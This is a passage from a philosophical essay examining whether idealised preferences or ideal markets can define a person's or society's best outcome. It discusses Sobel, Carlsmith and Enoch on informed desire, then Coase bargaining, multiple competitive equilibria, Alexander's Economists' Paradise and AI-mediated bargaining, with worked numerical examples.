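Sobel's main objection concerns how the informed self could get its information. To say which life is best for Ines, it has to compare all the lives she could lead. Sobel argues that descriptions of those lives would not be enough, because some experiences teach a person things that no description can. The informed self would therefore have to live the lives.

If she lives them one after another, the early ones change how she experiences the later ones. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Once she has experienced one possible first kiss, she can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone.

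She might instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel sees two problems with this amnesia model. Remembering a life from a very different outlook may be unlike living it, so she could still misjudge it. And the sudden return of thousands of lifetimes might drive her mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps nobody similar enough to Ines to speak for her would stay sane.

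The pseudonymous essayist Gwern surveys the replies in *Against utilitarianism*. In a 2006 dissertation, Anton Tupa denied the first step. He argued that a judge with enough factual knowledge could assess a life without adopting the outlook of the person living it. On this view, an informed Ines can know that she would be lonely by March, and how much she would mind, without having been lonely. Living a life can also be a poor way to judge it. A year on heroin would teach Ines how strongly an addict wants heroin, but few people would see that craving as a reason to give her any.

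Other writers accept that the judge needs experience but think the judge could handle it. Beaulieu argued in a 1997 thesis that someone with enough memory could appreciate very different points of view. Stephen Campbell (2006) proposed comparing lives two at a time, with a points system to resolve ties and circular rankings. He argued that the result should be accurate even if it isn't perfectly precise, much as when people rank flavours of ice cream.

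Gwern himself replies that Sobel assumes the judge must never err. A follower of any moral theory might err in some situation, for instance if the right act depends on whether a certain computer program will ever stop running, which no general method can determine. If the possibility of error refuted a moral theory, it would refute all of them. A theory with a more modest standard could tolerate a judge who has incomplete information.

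This is a good defence of idealisation as a method of finding out what is good for Ines, but it is less useful to someone who says that the judge's verdict is what *makes* a life good for her. If the verdict can be mistaken, something else must determine what is good for her. A defender of the definition would do better to say that there is sometimes no fact about which life is better. A reader of Gwern's essay suggested this, comparing a person's good to baldness, which has both clear and unclear cases. If some well-informed versions of Ines recommend the island and others the city, perhaps neither life is better for her.

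### When the order decides

A numerical example shows the problem with living lives in sequence. Suppose we score Ines's preference for quiet over company from 0 to 1, and she starts at 0.5, meaning she is indifferent. From inside the quiet life the score is 1, and from inside the sociable life it is 0. Each time she tries a life, her score moves halfway towards the score from inside that life.

| Order of trial | Start | After the first life | After the second life | She now prefers |
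|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, then company | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | Company |
| Company, then quiet | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | Quiet |

In both orders, she has had the same experiences by the end and prefers the one she had last. This holds for any starting taste *s* between 0 and 1, because trying quiet first takes her to *s*/4 + 1/4, which is always below 0.5, and trying company first takes her to *s*/4 + 1/2, which is always above it. More experience doesn't settle her preference. If she keeps alternating, her starting taste soon stops mattering, and she keeps moving between about 1/3 after each spell of company and about 2/3 after each spell of quiet.

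It is unclear whether any one order should take priority over the others. We could use the order in which she would naturally come across the two lives, but that might depend on which employer wrote to her first. We could let her choose, but she would have to do so before she knew anything about either life. The first-kiss example suggests that experiences that require innocence should come early. That rules out some orders, but if two experiences both require innocence, they can't both come first.

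Averaging over the two orders gives *s*/4 + 3/8. This is above 0.5 exactly when *s* is, so the average favours whichever life Ines was leaning towards before she had tried anything, or neither if she was indifferent.

Sobel's ice cream tester doesn't face this difficulty, because the tester assumes that a person has a settled taste and that the order of the samples distorts only her report of it. Ines's trials change her taste itself, so she may not have a settled taste at all.

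The result also depends on how she learns. If the second life moved her only a third of the way, both orders would leave her at 0.5, and someone who started at 0.8 would end at 0.6 either way. So a philosopher could avoid the problem by requiring the informed self to give every experience equal weight, regardless of order. But if real people give more weight to recent experience, the informed self would learn differently from Ines, and someone would have to explain why that way of learning is ideal.

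Ines would be content with whichever life she had tried last, but people can also face real choices that they would regret either way. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers a person who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. We can't use her preferences to determine which option is better for her until we decide whether to use the ones she would have if married or the ones she would have if single. Bykvist also argues that we risk incoherence if we accept both that preferences determine what is *better* for a person and that desires determine what is *good* for her.

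### A parliament of selves

We could consult many versions of Ines instead of choosing one. Bostrom's parliamentary model, which Yudkowsky borrowed for bargaining between different people, can also be used within one person. A computer would model how Ines might develop from different ages and along different paths, and some of these versions would become delegates who vote and trade.

This model addresses Sobel's "too many voices" objection. The informed Ines of today may disagree with the informed Ines of ten years from now, and it seems arbitrary to listen to only one of them. In this model, they can negotiate. Nobody has to live more than one life, so the model doesn't require amnesia between lives or risk driving anyone mad with the memory of them all.

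The parliament has problems, however. If some lives can only be judged from inside, no delegate can properly judge the others' lives, and each may overrate her own. If most of the possible paths would drive Ines mad, choosing delegates at random would produce a mostly mad parliament. Delegates modelled in great detail might also be people in their own right. Finally, the delegates need a common measure of how much each cares, so the familiar difficulty of comparing different people's welfare arises even for one person.

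A parliament with one delegate from each row of the table would deadlock, because one delegate would prefer company and the other would prefer quiet by the same margin. Suppose instead that Ines starts at 0.8. The delegate who tried quiet first ends at 0.45 and slightly prefers company, while the other ends at 0.7 and prefers quiet more strongly. They tie if each delegate gets one equal vote, but quiet wins if votes are weighted by strength of preference. So the outcome depends on the parliament's rules, which someone has to choose before the delegates can meet.

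How much this matters depends on what the parliament is for. A rough parliament can be very useful to an AI that has to avoid giving Ines bleach when she asks for water. But a philosopher who defines Ines's good as whatever the parliament decides needs it to give a definite answer in every case, or must accept that sometimes there is none.

### Many ways to present a fact

Even if we fix the order in which Ines learns the facts, she can learn them in different forms. She might read that the island has gales on 90 days a year, watch a film of one, or read the diary of a warden who loved them. David Velleman raised this objection in 1988 against Brandt, who wanted people to represent the facts in an ideally vivid way. Words, pictures and stories can all represent the same fact vividly, but a person may react differently to each, and there is no obvious reason to call any one of them ideal.

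The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 essay on the limits of idealised values gives an example in which imagining something more vividly seems to be an improvement. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows that the same money would probably save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity. If he pictured those lives more vividly, he would donate the money. Most readers will think that he would then be seeing more clearly. But he could also vividly picture his daughter learning to play the piano, so the definition would have to specify how long he spends on each picture.

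Lewis and Sobel have a partial answer. If the purpose is to know what an option would be like, the best presentation is the one closest to the experience itself, so a stay on the island is better than a table of wind speeds. But this answer brings back the problem of trying lives in order, and it gives little guidance about Denny, because his donation matters mostly for its effects on other people.

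Don Loeb (1995) added that learning enough about every possible life would take many lifetimes, and that new information might keep changing the verdict. He also rejected Brandt's proposal to stop at what scientists know now, because Ines's good would then change with the state of science. Gwern replies that a sufficiently powerful mind would not share these human limits, and that the laws of human psychology describe only one of the kinds of mind that physics allows. That may be true, but the further the informed self gets from human psychology, the less clear it is that its preferences determine what is good for Ines.

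### Can the informed self speak for the actual one?

People who define a person's good by what she would want with full information usually want that good to stay connected to her. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that full information might give a person new concerns and a new character, and that she might regard this informed version of herself as a stranger. It is then unclear why the stranger's wishes should count as hers. Rosati also doubted that all the relevant information could fit into a single point of view, because what a person can appreciate depends partly on the sort of person she is.

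Robert Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, traces the appeal of desire-based theories to the similar thought that the aims by which we judge a person's life should not be completely alien to her. Railton likewise required that a person's good not be "intolerably alienating" to her.

Sobel answers that a benefit can suit someone who doesn't yet want it. If someone would like butter pecan ice cream on trying it, it is already connected to their tastes. Visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and it would be strange if they refused to ask on the grounds that the answer would give them desires alien to them.

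A restaurant recommendation changes one belief and leaves the rest of the person unchanged. Carlsmith asks what would happen if someone had full information. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who recommends filling the world with intricate, apparently non-conscious patterns of light that flow between tiny mirrors. The closest he can get to explaining their appeal is to compare them to abstract jazz. The alternative he considers is a world of happy puppies, which he can at least see the point of. By hypothesis, he would agree with this version of himself if he went through the same changes, but he doubts that this settles anything.

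One way to reduce the distance is to require that the informed self be able to explain its advice. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that something like this follows from Railton's own formula. The informed Ines can't want Ines to want something that would be irrational for her to want, so Ines must have some rational way to acquire the desire. What the informed self could reasonably want her to want therefore depends on what it could reliably convey to her. This limits the advice to what Ines could rationally come to accept, but it is awkward for a theory of what is good for her. If a life on the island would delight Ines for reasons nobody could explain to her, it seems odd that the difficulty of explaining it should make the life less good.

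### If preferences make things good, why correct them?

Enoch's challenge applies even if the informed self gives one clear answer. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), he poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks that desires ground a person's good. That view gives a natural reason to rely on actual desires, but these often lead people to things that do them no good. Idealised desires lead to more plausible conclusions, but Enoch thinks the obvious reason to prefer them is that they are better at detecting a good that exists independently of our desires.

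Enoch considers three other justifications. First, idealised desires may match our convictions about what benefits people. Enoch replies that many theories could be made to match, so a good theory needs something more to recommend it. Second, people already idealise when they try to imagine an option fully before deciding. Enoch thinks this shows only that they believe there is an independent answer to find. Third, a philosopher might say that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer idealised desires as a replacement. Enoch grants that his argument does not refute this. This concession is significant because, as Sobel observes, Brandt, Railton and Lewis all offered their theories in roughly this spirit.

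Sobel's own answer uses a phrase from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who tied the good to what someone would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. If Ines longs for the island because she imagines it as sunny and full of puffins, her longing is in one sense not for the actual island. Correcting her picture shows whether she wants the island as it is. As with the ice cream, making the correction requires no prior view about which option is better. Sobel adds that someone who wanted to rig a theory to give convenient answers would be unlikely to choose one whose answers are so hard to discover.

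Donald Hubin avoids hypothetical desires by counting only the things Ines already wants for their own sake. Information corrects her beliefs about how to get them. If the island disappoints her, he takes that as a sign that she never had a basic desire for that kind of life. Enoch replies that this view also needs a reason for counting some of her actual desires and ignoring others.

I think Sobel's answer meets the challenge for information, provided that a perfect forecast is possible.

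Sobel accepts that proviso, and writes that an idealisation loses this justification if it cannot guarantee such a forecast. But in 1994 he had argued that nobody could have a perfect forecast of all her possible lives, so his defence of idealisation depends on someone answering his earlier objection. He still regards informed-desire theories as the most plausible available.

Even a perfect forecast would explain only why Ines should know about the weather, not why she should be calm, consistent or free of spite. Dale Dorsey argues that both sides of this debate have overlooked differences between the roles idealisation can play. He holds that subjectivism, the view that a person's attitudes determine her good, does require idealised attitudes, but of a different kind from those most subjectivists have in mind. Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the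 Hook*.

### Who chooses the idealisation?

Carlsmith is sympathetic to idealisation, which he describes as something like his best guess about the nature of value. To explain his doubts, he starts with a robot whose program contains the goal of making paperclips. We can learn what the robot values by reading its program, without idealising it. If we did idealise it by giving it any amount of knowledge, we could check that the goal stayed the same. Human values aren't written down like this. They are a tangle of habits, feelings and principles, which idealisation is supposed to make coherent. So we can't check whether the process has preserved a person's values, because on this theory her values are whatever the process produces.

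Suppose a novel reliably turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. A fully informed person would presumably have read it. An altruist might call the book brainwashing before reading it, but would call it a revelation afterwards. Carlsmith doubts that the theory can determine which judgement is right.

He considers three ways to select the correct process. One is to rely on full information alone, on the grounds that a fully informed person has learned everything there is to know about the world. But if the facts Ines knows now don't settle whether she should care more about quiet or company, it is hard to see why the remaining facts would.

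We might instead use the process she currently endorses. But she may be undecided about that too, and even if she isn't, her views about how to reflect would have authority over everything else she cares about. Those views also couldn't be corrected, and some people would endorse a process that protected their present beliefs from all further evidence.

The last possibility is to use the process that Ines would endorse after idealisation. This is circular unless we already know which idealisation to use. It is also not enough for the person a process produces to approve of it, since someone brainwashed into wanting to make paperclips would be grateful for the brainwashing. Adding more checks leads to a regress. If ten copies of Ines reflect for a thousand years, a hundred copies could reflect for a million, and they might find a mistake that the first ten had missed.

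Carlsmith still sees some use in idealisation. Many reasonable processes might lead to the same place, and even if they don't, they may agree about a lot. For example, he expects that hardly any of his possible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him. Where idealised selves disagree, he thinks a person has to decide which of them to listen to, and that this decision partly creates her values rather than discovering them. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith responds that the friend is free to reject that self.

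If Carlsmith is right, Ines can treat her idealised preferences as advice rather than orders. If every well-informed version of her would reject a third job offer, from a firm that would cheat her of her wages, she has a strong reason to turn it down. But they might leave the choice between the island and the city to her. This will disappoint anyone who wants there always to be a correct answer, and Carlsmith admits that he has not fully worked out how a choice can create a standard without being arbitrary.

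### From a person to a process

The same questions arise when we use an ideal process to choose for a whole society. Suppose we run the process twice with the same people and facts, changing only the order in which people learn things or meet one another, and the two runs produce different outcomes. If we treat the process as evidence of which outcome is best, we can say that at least one run went wrong. But if we think the process makes an outcome best, we have to say that each outcome is best in its own run, so "the best outcome" has no meaning until we specify the run.

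On a mixed view, some outcomes may be bad whatever process selects them, such as one in which everybody starves, but an acceptable outcome may be best for people because they chose it in a suitable way. For example, a group of friends may have no better reason to pick one decent restaurant over another than that they voted for it. The process is then evidence about which outcomes are acceptable, and it also settles the choice among them.

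Asking the winners whether the process was good would not help. A ruler it put in charge would probably approve of it, and so would people it made rich, just as the paperclip maker approves of the brainwashing. Yudkowsky's plan to let an initial procedure choose its own replacement has the same problem. If the replacement endorses the procedure that chose it, the two are consistent, but a bad procedure's replacement could endorse it too.

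## What would an ideal market produce?

People in an ideal market keep their preferences and trade until no remaining deal would benefit everyone involved. Economists have studied markets in which many buyers and sellers respond to prices that none of them can influence, and markets in which small groups bargain directly. Under the right conditions, both kinds of trading reach the Pareto frontier, but neither reliably leads to a single point on it.

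### Why market prices leave no gains unused

Suppose everyone owns some goods and can trade them at fixed prices. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which each person gets the bundle she likes best among those she can afford, and demand equals supply for every good. According to the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu independently found the modern proof in 1951, and Geanakoplos, in *Kenneth Arrow's Contributions to General Equilibrium*, calls their proof the most important argument in neoclassical economics.

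To prove this, suppose some other division of the same goods would make everyone better off. At the equilibrium prices, each person's new bundle must cost more than her original goods were worth, because otherwise she would have bought it. So all the new bundles together cost more than all the goods in the economy. But the new bundles consist of those same goods, so this is impossible. In symbols, let *p* be the list of prices, *eᵢ* what person *i* owned at the start and *yᵢ* her new bundle. Then *p*·*yᵢ* > *p*·*eᵢ* for everyone, and therefore *p*·Σ*yᵢ* > *p*·Σ*eᵢ*, although Σ*yᵢ* = Σ*eᵢ*. Nearly the same argument rules out a change that helps one person and leaves the rest as well off as before, provided people would always like a little more of something.

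Earlier proofs assumed that everyone consumes some of every good. While listening to a talk about housing, Arrow noticed how unrealistic this was, since most people live in one kind of house and consume none of the others.

The theorem still needs strong conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists stable preferences, equal and open access to information, no one-sided bargaining power and no effects on third parties. The theorem also needs a market for everything people care about, including protection against every risk. Arrow handled risk by treating an apple in New York as a different commodity depending on how much snow falls in Paris. Geanakoplos notes that if some of these markets are missing, everyone could typically do better just by trading the existing securities differently.

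Even when the conditions hold, the theorem doesn't say who ends up with what. If one person owns everything, she keeps everything, and that is efficient. (A second welfare theorem concerns the efficient outcomes a market can reach if somebody redistributes the endowments first.)

### One economy, three outcomes

Arrow and Debreu proved in 1954 that a competitive equilibrium exists under quite general assumptions, as Lionel McKenzie did separately. So defining the best outcome as "whatever a competitive market would produce" usually identifies at least one outcome, but it may identify several. In *An Example of a Trading Economy With Three Competitive Equilibria*, Shapley and Shubik (1977) gave a numerical example in which the same people, with the same tastes and property, could reach any of three equilibria.

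Toda and Walsh (2024), in *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium*, describe an even simpler economy of this kind. To put numbers on it, suppose Lena and Omar each own 10 apples and 10 loaves. Each of them gets *u*(*x*) = *x* − *x*²/40 from *x* units of a good, so nobody would want more than 20 of anything. Lena prefers bread, and her utility is 0.1*u*(apples) + 0.9*u*(loaves). Omar prefers apples, and his weights are the other way round. If a loaf costs *p* apples, supply equals demand when

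9*p*³ − 41*p*² + 41*p* − 9 = 0,

which has three solutions.

| Price of a loaf, in apples | Lena has | Omar has | Lena's utility | Omar's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no trade) | 10 apples, 10 loaves | 10 apples, 10 loaves | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.31 | 7.1 apples, 19.6 loaves | 12.9 apples, 0.4 loaves | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 2 apples, 18 loaves | 18 apples, 2 loaves | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 3.25 | 0.4 apples, 12.9 loaves | 19.6 apples, 7.1 loaves | 7.9 | 9.6 |

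All three equilibria are efficient, but Lena does best when bread is cheap and Omar does best when it is expensive. The high price sustains itself by making Omar rich. He soon has nearly all the apples he could want, so he keeps seven of his loaves instead of two, and the price stays high because so few loaves are for sale.

The equal outcome is also unstable, though it looks like the natural choice. If the price of a loaf rises slightly above 1, people want more bread than there is, and if shortages push prices up, the price climbs to 3.25. If the price drops slightly below 1, it keeps falling to 0.31. So the definition fails the test of stability as well as uniqueness.

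How much this matters depends on how common such economies are. Toda and Walsh concede that the utility function in this example is arguably pathological, since it makes people less willing to take a given risk as they get richer. If *u* is a logarithm instead, the only equilibrium price is 1. But they have also found three equilibria with utility functions that economists use routinely. In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed that individuals with ordinary preferences can together produce almost any pattern of market demand, and any finite number of equilibria.

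A market has exactly one equilibrium if everyone starts with the same goods in the same proportions, though not necessarily in the same amounts, and if nobody changes the proportions in which they buy goods as they get richer. Someone who defines the best outcome by an ideal market could stipulate the first condition, since it concerns what people start with. But the second concerns tastes, and real people don't satisfy it. For example, they spend a smaller share of their money on bread as they get richer.

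### Bargaining over noise

Noise, smoke and other side effects usually have no price, so the first welfare theorem doesn't cover them. Economists used to conclude that the state should tax or restrict whoever causes the harm. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that this view overlooks the harm to the person taxed or restricted. If a confectioner's machines disturb the doctor next door, stopping the machines harms the confectioner. We have to decide which of them may harm the other, and we should try to avoid the more serious harm.

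He also argued that if bargaining costs nothing, the two parties will avoid the more serious harm by themselves. In his main example, a rancher's third steer would trample $3 worth of a farmer's crops. If the rancher is liable for the damage, keeping the steer costs him $3. If he isn't liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, so keeping it means turning down that money. The rancher therefore keeps the same number of cattle either way.

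Suppose a noisy machine earns a factory £100 a day and costs a neighbour £150 a day in lost sleep. If the factory has the right to make noise, the neighbour can pay it between £100 and £150 a day to stop, and both gain. If the neighbour has the right to quiet, the factory would have to pay her at least £150 a day for permission, which is more than the machine earns. The machine stops in both cases, but the neighbour has to pay only if the factory has the right to make noise.

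Suppose the neighbour is poor. She could pay at most £80 a day for quiet, but if she had the right to it, she wouldn't give it up for less than £150.

| The neighbour… | Factory has the right to make noise | Neighbour has the right to quiet |
|---|---|---|
| would pay or accept £150 | Quiet; she pays £100 to £150 | Quiet; nobody pays |
| would pay £80 but demand £150 | Noise; nobody pays | Quiet; nobody pays |

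If the factory has the right to make noise, the noise continues, because she would pay at most £80 for quiet and the noise is worth £100 to the factory. If she has the right to quiet, the noise stops, because the factory would pay at most £100 and she would accept no less than £150. Both outcomes are efficient, so a perfect market would change neither. What an ideal market would do about the noise therefore depends on who is given the right.

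The market can't assign the rights either. We might auction them, and the factory would win with a bid of just over £80. But if we hold an auction, we assume that the factory already owns its money and that nobody yet owns the quiet. If we instead asked each side how much compensation it would need to do without the right, the neighbour would need £150 and the factory £100, so the neighbour would win.

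Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, separates two claims that economists often treat as one: that costless bargaining leads to an efficient outcome, and that it leads to the same use of resources whoever holds the rights. The second claim requires, among other things, that wealth doesn't limit what people can offer. *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) adds that the standard proof assumes no endowment effect, the tendency to demand more for something one owns than one would pay to get it.

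The claim about efficiency has a different weakness. Some critics have called Coase's result a tautology, because it assumes that people make every mutually beneficial deal, which already means that none are left to make. The first welfare theorem doesn't have this problem, because it derives efficiency from people who look only at prices and never try to find a mutually beneficial deal.

Real bargainers often miss such deals, for example when many people share the benefit. If the noise costs three neighbours £50 each, together they could afford to stop the machine, but each would rather the other two paid. They could solve this by agreeing that nobody pays unless everyone does. An ideal market includes that agreement by definition.

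### The Economists' Paradise

Scott Alexander takes this assumption to its extreme in *The Invisible Nation*. In his Economists' Paradise, every transaction is voluntary and honest, nobody uses force and everyone keeps their agreements. People always cooperate when they could gain by it. If a change would help some people more than it hurts others, the winners compensate the losers and the change goes ahead. People who share a pasture or fishery agree on a reasonable plan for using it.

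Alexander argues that this would end hunger. He supposes that ending it would cost $50 billion a year, and that half of the billion people in rich countries would like to help a little. If each gave $2 a week, they would raise $52 billion a year. In reality each of them knows that $2 alone makes no difference, but in the Paradise they can all commit to paying if the others do. The money would also feed more people without corrupt officials and warlords.

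Bullying would end too. If most people dislike it, they can agree not to bully and to shun anyone who does. A would-be bully knows they will keep this agreement, so he never starts.

Alexander considers a harder case, in which a group he calls the Jocks bully the Nerds and don't mind if the Nerds shun them. If the Nerds suffer more than the Jocks gain, both groups can benefit from a deal in which the Nerds fix the Jocks' computers, or pay them, in return for being left alone. Alexander admits that this sounds repugnant, but he says it is better for both groups than bullying. He assumes that the Jocks would charge only enough to make up for the fun they give up, and would not threaten anyone to get more.

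Like a factory with the right to make noise, the Jocks collect a payment because they start out free to bully: Alexander's story forbids force but not insults. If the Nerds had a right not to be insulted, the Jocks would have to buy permission and probably couldn't afford it.

Nerds with nothing to offer might continue to be bullied. Alexander accepts this and says the Economists' Paradise falls short of a "Utilitarians' Paradise" because people with more money and power still get more of what they want.

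To close the gap, Alexander imagines that people make their agreements before they know who they will be. Suppose eleven commuters know that a runaway trolley will threaten ten of them on one track, and that the driver can divert it towards the eleventh on another. If none of them knows yet where they will be standing, all eleven would ask the driver to divert it, because this raises each person's chance of survival from 1 in 11 to 10 in 11. Similarly, two-year-olds who don't know whether they will grow up to be Jocks or Nerds would agree to ban bullying. If the bullying is racist, the toddlers already know which side they are on, so Alexander suggests asking them in the womb. He admits the theory has flaws. For example, someone could frighten the unborn into signing absurd contracts by telling them that torturers may be waiting outside.

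The idea comes from John Rawls, who called such ignorance a veil. It gives attractive results, but it does so by hiding from people the wealth, strength and talents they bring to a market. Carl Shulman, commenting on the essay, objected that most of its conclusions depend heavily on who gets to take part in the agreement and how they make decisions.

In a follow-up, *Cooperation Un-Veiled*, Alexander drops the veil, because a real king knows that he is a king. He imagines a hundred men ranked by strength, from Mr. 1, the weakest, to Mr. 100. They meet in random pairs, the stronger man can always rob the weaker, and a god enforces any promise they make. The weaker half would like a rule against robbery, and the stronger half would not. But Mr. 50 sees that none of the men who could rob him will sign, so by signing he would give up the chance to rob others and gain nothing. Once he refuses,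 Mr. 49 has the same reason to refuse, and so on down to Mr. 2. Even a ban on breaking people's ribs to relieve stress fails this way, because Mr. 100 has no reason to accept it. The weak could still pay the strong to stop, as the Nerds did, but then the god's enforcement protects only people who can afford to pay.

Alexander doubts that the negotiations have a single result. Neighbours might sign different agreements, everyone might sign one big agreement, or everyone might accept a few basic rules while each community adds stricter ones. The result might also depend on the order in which people reach their agreements. He suggests that having several possible results could be an advantage, since most people can tell a paradise from a hell but doubt that exactly one state of the world is best. That is a sensible view of morality, but it makes the Economists' Paradise a set of acceptable outcomes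 rather than a definition of the best one.

He also says he seems to have "rederived, kind of by accident" Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In his closing image, a wiser and stronger version of each person negotiates on their behalf, which is close to what Yudkowsky proposed. But CEV starts by giving everyone an equal say, whereas people in the Economists' Paradise have as much influence as their possessions can buy, unless they sign before birth.

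### When no deal lasts

With three or more bargainers, perfect bargaining may have no stable result. Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen showed this in 1981 with two factories, A and B, whose smoke raises the costs of a laundry, C. *The empty core in the Coase theorem* (Guzzini and Palestrini, 2009) sets out the profits each possible group of these firms could earn.

| Group | Joint profit |
|---|---|
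| A alone | $3,000 |
| B alone | $8,000 |
| C alone | $24,000 |
| A and B | $15,000 |
| A and C | $31,000 |
| B and C | $36,000 |
| All three | $40,000 |

The total is highest, at $40,000, when both factories close. If the factories are liable for their smoke, the laundry can make them stop. The smoke costs the laundry $16,000, and the factories together earn only $15,000, so they can't afford to buy its permission.

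If the factories have the right to pollute, the laundry must pay them to close. Any lasting deal has to give each pair of firms at least what the two could earn by themselves, since otherwise they would leave. So A and B need at least $15,000 between them, A and C need $31,000, and B and C need $36,000. These add up to $82,000 but count each firm twice, so the three firms together need at least half that, $41,000, and they have only $40,000. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group would want to leave, and here it is empty.

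Suppose the three agree on $4,750 for A, $9,750 for B and $25,500 for C. B and C could make $36,000 without A, $750 more than they are getting between them, so they leave. A is now back to $3,000 and makes C a better offer. C accepts, which leaves B alone, so B approaches A. Since bargaining is free, this can go on for ever. The majority vote over the division of £4,000 from the vacant plot cycled for the same reason.

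Coase replied in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core* by working through the cycle. If each new pair splits its gains equally, the firms' average profits settle at about $4,333, $9,333 and $25,333. These sum to $39,000, and all three firms would do better under the original deal. So they would sign a contract with penalties large enough to stop anyone leaving.

Aivazian and Callen answered in 2003 that penalty clauses don't belong in a world where changing a deal costs nothing. Guzzini and Palestrini offer some support for Coase by adding a loss of reputation each time a firm breaks its word. If the loss is large enough, a deal between all three firms becomes stable, although they might never reach it.

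An ideal market in which everyone keeps their agreements is closer to Coase's version, and I think he is right that the cycling would stop there. But many divisions of the $40,000 would be better for every firm than cycling endlessly, and the firms would be stuck with whichever one they happened to sign. So binding contracts ensure that the firms reach an outcome, but don't determine which one.

An empty core may also be uncommon. Medema reports a calculation that bargaining succeeds in five-sixths of cases if all possible payoffs are equally likely. He points out that the example works only if the two factories earn more together than apart; otherwise, the laundry could make a separate deal with each.

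### Dividing the gains

Two people who agree to trade must still settle on a price. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth argued that with few traders the result is indeterminate, like the payments in the dispute over the vacant plot. According to the HET Website's *Edgeworth's Conjecture*, the range of possible deals, called the core, shrinks as more traders join, until only competitive equilibria remain. There may still be several of these equilibria. Shubik and Kumar, in *A Computational Analysis of the Core of a Trading Economy*, studied an economy with three and found that as they added traders, the core split into two pieces and later into three.

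For small groups, John Nash proposed in 1950 choosing the deal that maximises the product of people's gains in utility, where each person's gain is measured against what she would get without an agreement. He proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions: the result is efficient, people in identical positions gain equally, the units of utility don't matter, and removing unchosen deals doesn't change the result.

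If an extra pound is worth the same to a person no matter how many she has, the rule splits the gains equally. The neighbour who values quiet at £150 would pay the factory £125, so each side would gain £25. Ada, Bruno and Carla would each get about £1,333 of the £4,000 the workshop creates. Ada would pay Bruno £3,333 and Carla £4,333.

The split is less equal if one person is poor. Suppose a rich woman and a poor woman will receive £100 if they agree how to divide it. The rich woman's utility is the number of pounds she gets, *x*. The poor woman's is the square root of her share, because the first few pounds matter most to her. Nash's rule maximises *x*√(100 − *x*), which gives the rich woman £66.67 and the poor woman £33.33. The poor woman has more to fear from ending up with nothing, so she accepts less.

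The philosopher David Gauthier proposed an equally precise rule, under which each bargainer gives up the same fraction of the most she could have gained. The rich woman would then get about £61.80. Either rule would make an ideal market's outcome more definite, but somebody has to choose the rule, and reasonable people could prefer one that favours the poor. The result also depends on what happens if the talks fail, so people have a reason to make threats.

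### Does a perfect market need morality?

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that a perfectly competitive market would be a "morally free zone", and that morality becomes necessary when markets fail. For him, morality is a set of limits on self-interest that rational people would accept because everyone does better when everyone observes them. Fishermen who share a lake need such limits, since each gains by catching more but together they would ruin the lake. In a perfect market, however, people who pursue only their own interests reach an efficient outcome. No rule of restraint could make them all better off, so they have no reason to agree to one.

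The main objection is that the market already depends on moral rules. A baker who could steal flour without being caught would do better by stealing it, so self-interest alone doesn't explain why he pays. The definition of a perfect market excludes theft and fraud. It also assumes that the miller owns the flour. If the miller's grandfather seized the mill by force, the baker may have a moral complaint about every price he pays, even though the trade itself is free and efficient.

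Gauthier knew that a market needs a starting point, so he began with a moral rule that people may not better their own position by worsening someone else's. This rule limits what they can claim to own before trade begins. His claim is therefore narrower than the slogan suggests. He holds that trading needs no further moral limits once people have a right to what they own and nobody cheats or harms outsiders. That seems plausible, but most of the moral questions are then about who owns what, such as whether the neighbour who can pay only £80 for quiet was already entitled to it.

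### Letting machines do the bargaining

Coase thought of costless bargaining as a useful fiction. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier argued that AI could bring it much closer to reality. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and can negotiate with millions of others instantly. If your child has asthma, your agent might charge diesel trucks a fee to use your street, and each truck's agent would decide whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needed to get to hospital, everyone's agents would drop the fee.

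Krier also addresses people who hold out for an absurd price. When a developer wants to put up an ugly building, the homeowners could form a club in which each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. Software turns these into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that because everyone receives the same price, exaggerating gains nothing and may prevent the deal. Homeowners who habitually demand huge sums would pay a tax on the values they claim. People might still not reveal their lowest price, since it is private information, and easy communication doesn't solve that problem by itself.

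Krier concedes that the agents can't decide who starts with which rights. A poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash, even if he values clean air highly. So Krier calls the initial allocation a constitutional choice, and would start from existing law and change it democratically. He suggests publicly funded agents for the poor. Some community decisions would go to a vote in which wealth doesn't count, and the state would still enforce contracts and ban activities that risk catastrophes such as engineered pandemics.

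These concessions are reasonable, but they leave a lot for politics to decide. If the people on a street bargain about the factory's noise, they may lose because they are poor, though they would probably win a vote because there are more of them. Someone has to choose between bargaining and voting for each kind of dispute, and if the agents bargain over that choice too, the result will favour the rich.

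Readers raised other objections on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay. One argued that effort is sometimes useful, because writing a job application shows that the applicant is serious, and AI has made it easy to flood employers with applications. Another worried that rich people would have more capable agents, which could cheat the payment system or bribe whoever enforces it. A third thought that firms would often not want to negotiate with individual customers. A fourth pointed out that we could already put prices on many more things, and that people hate it.

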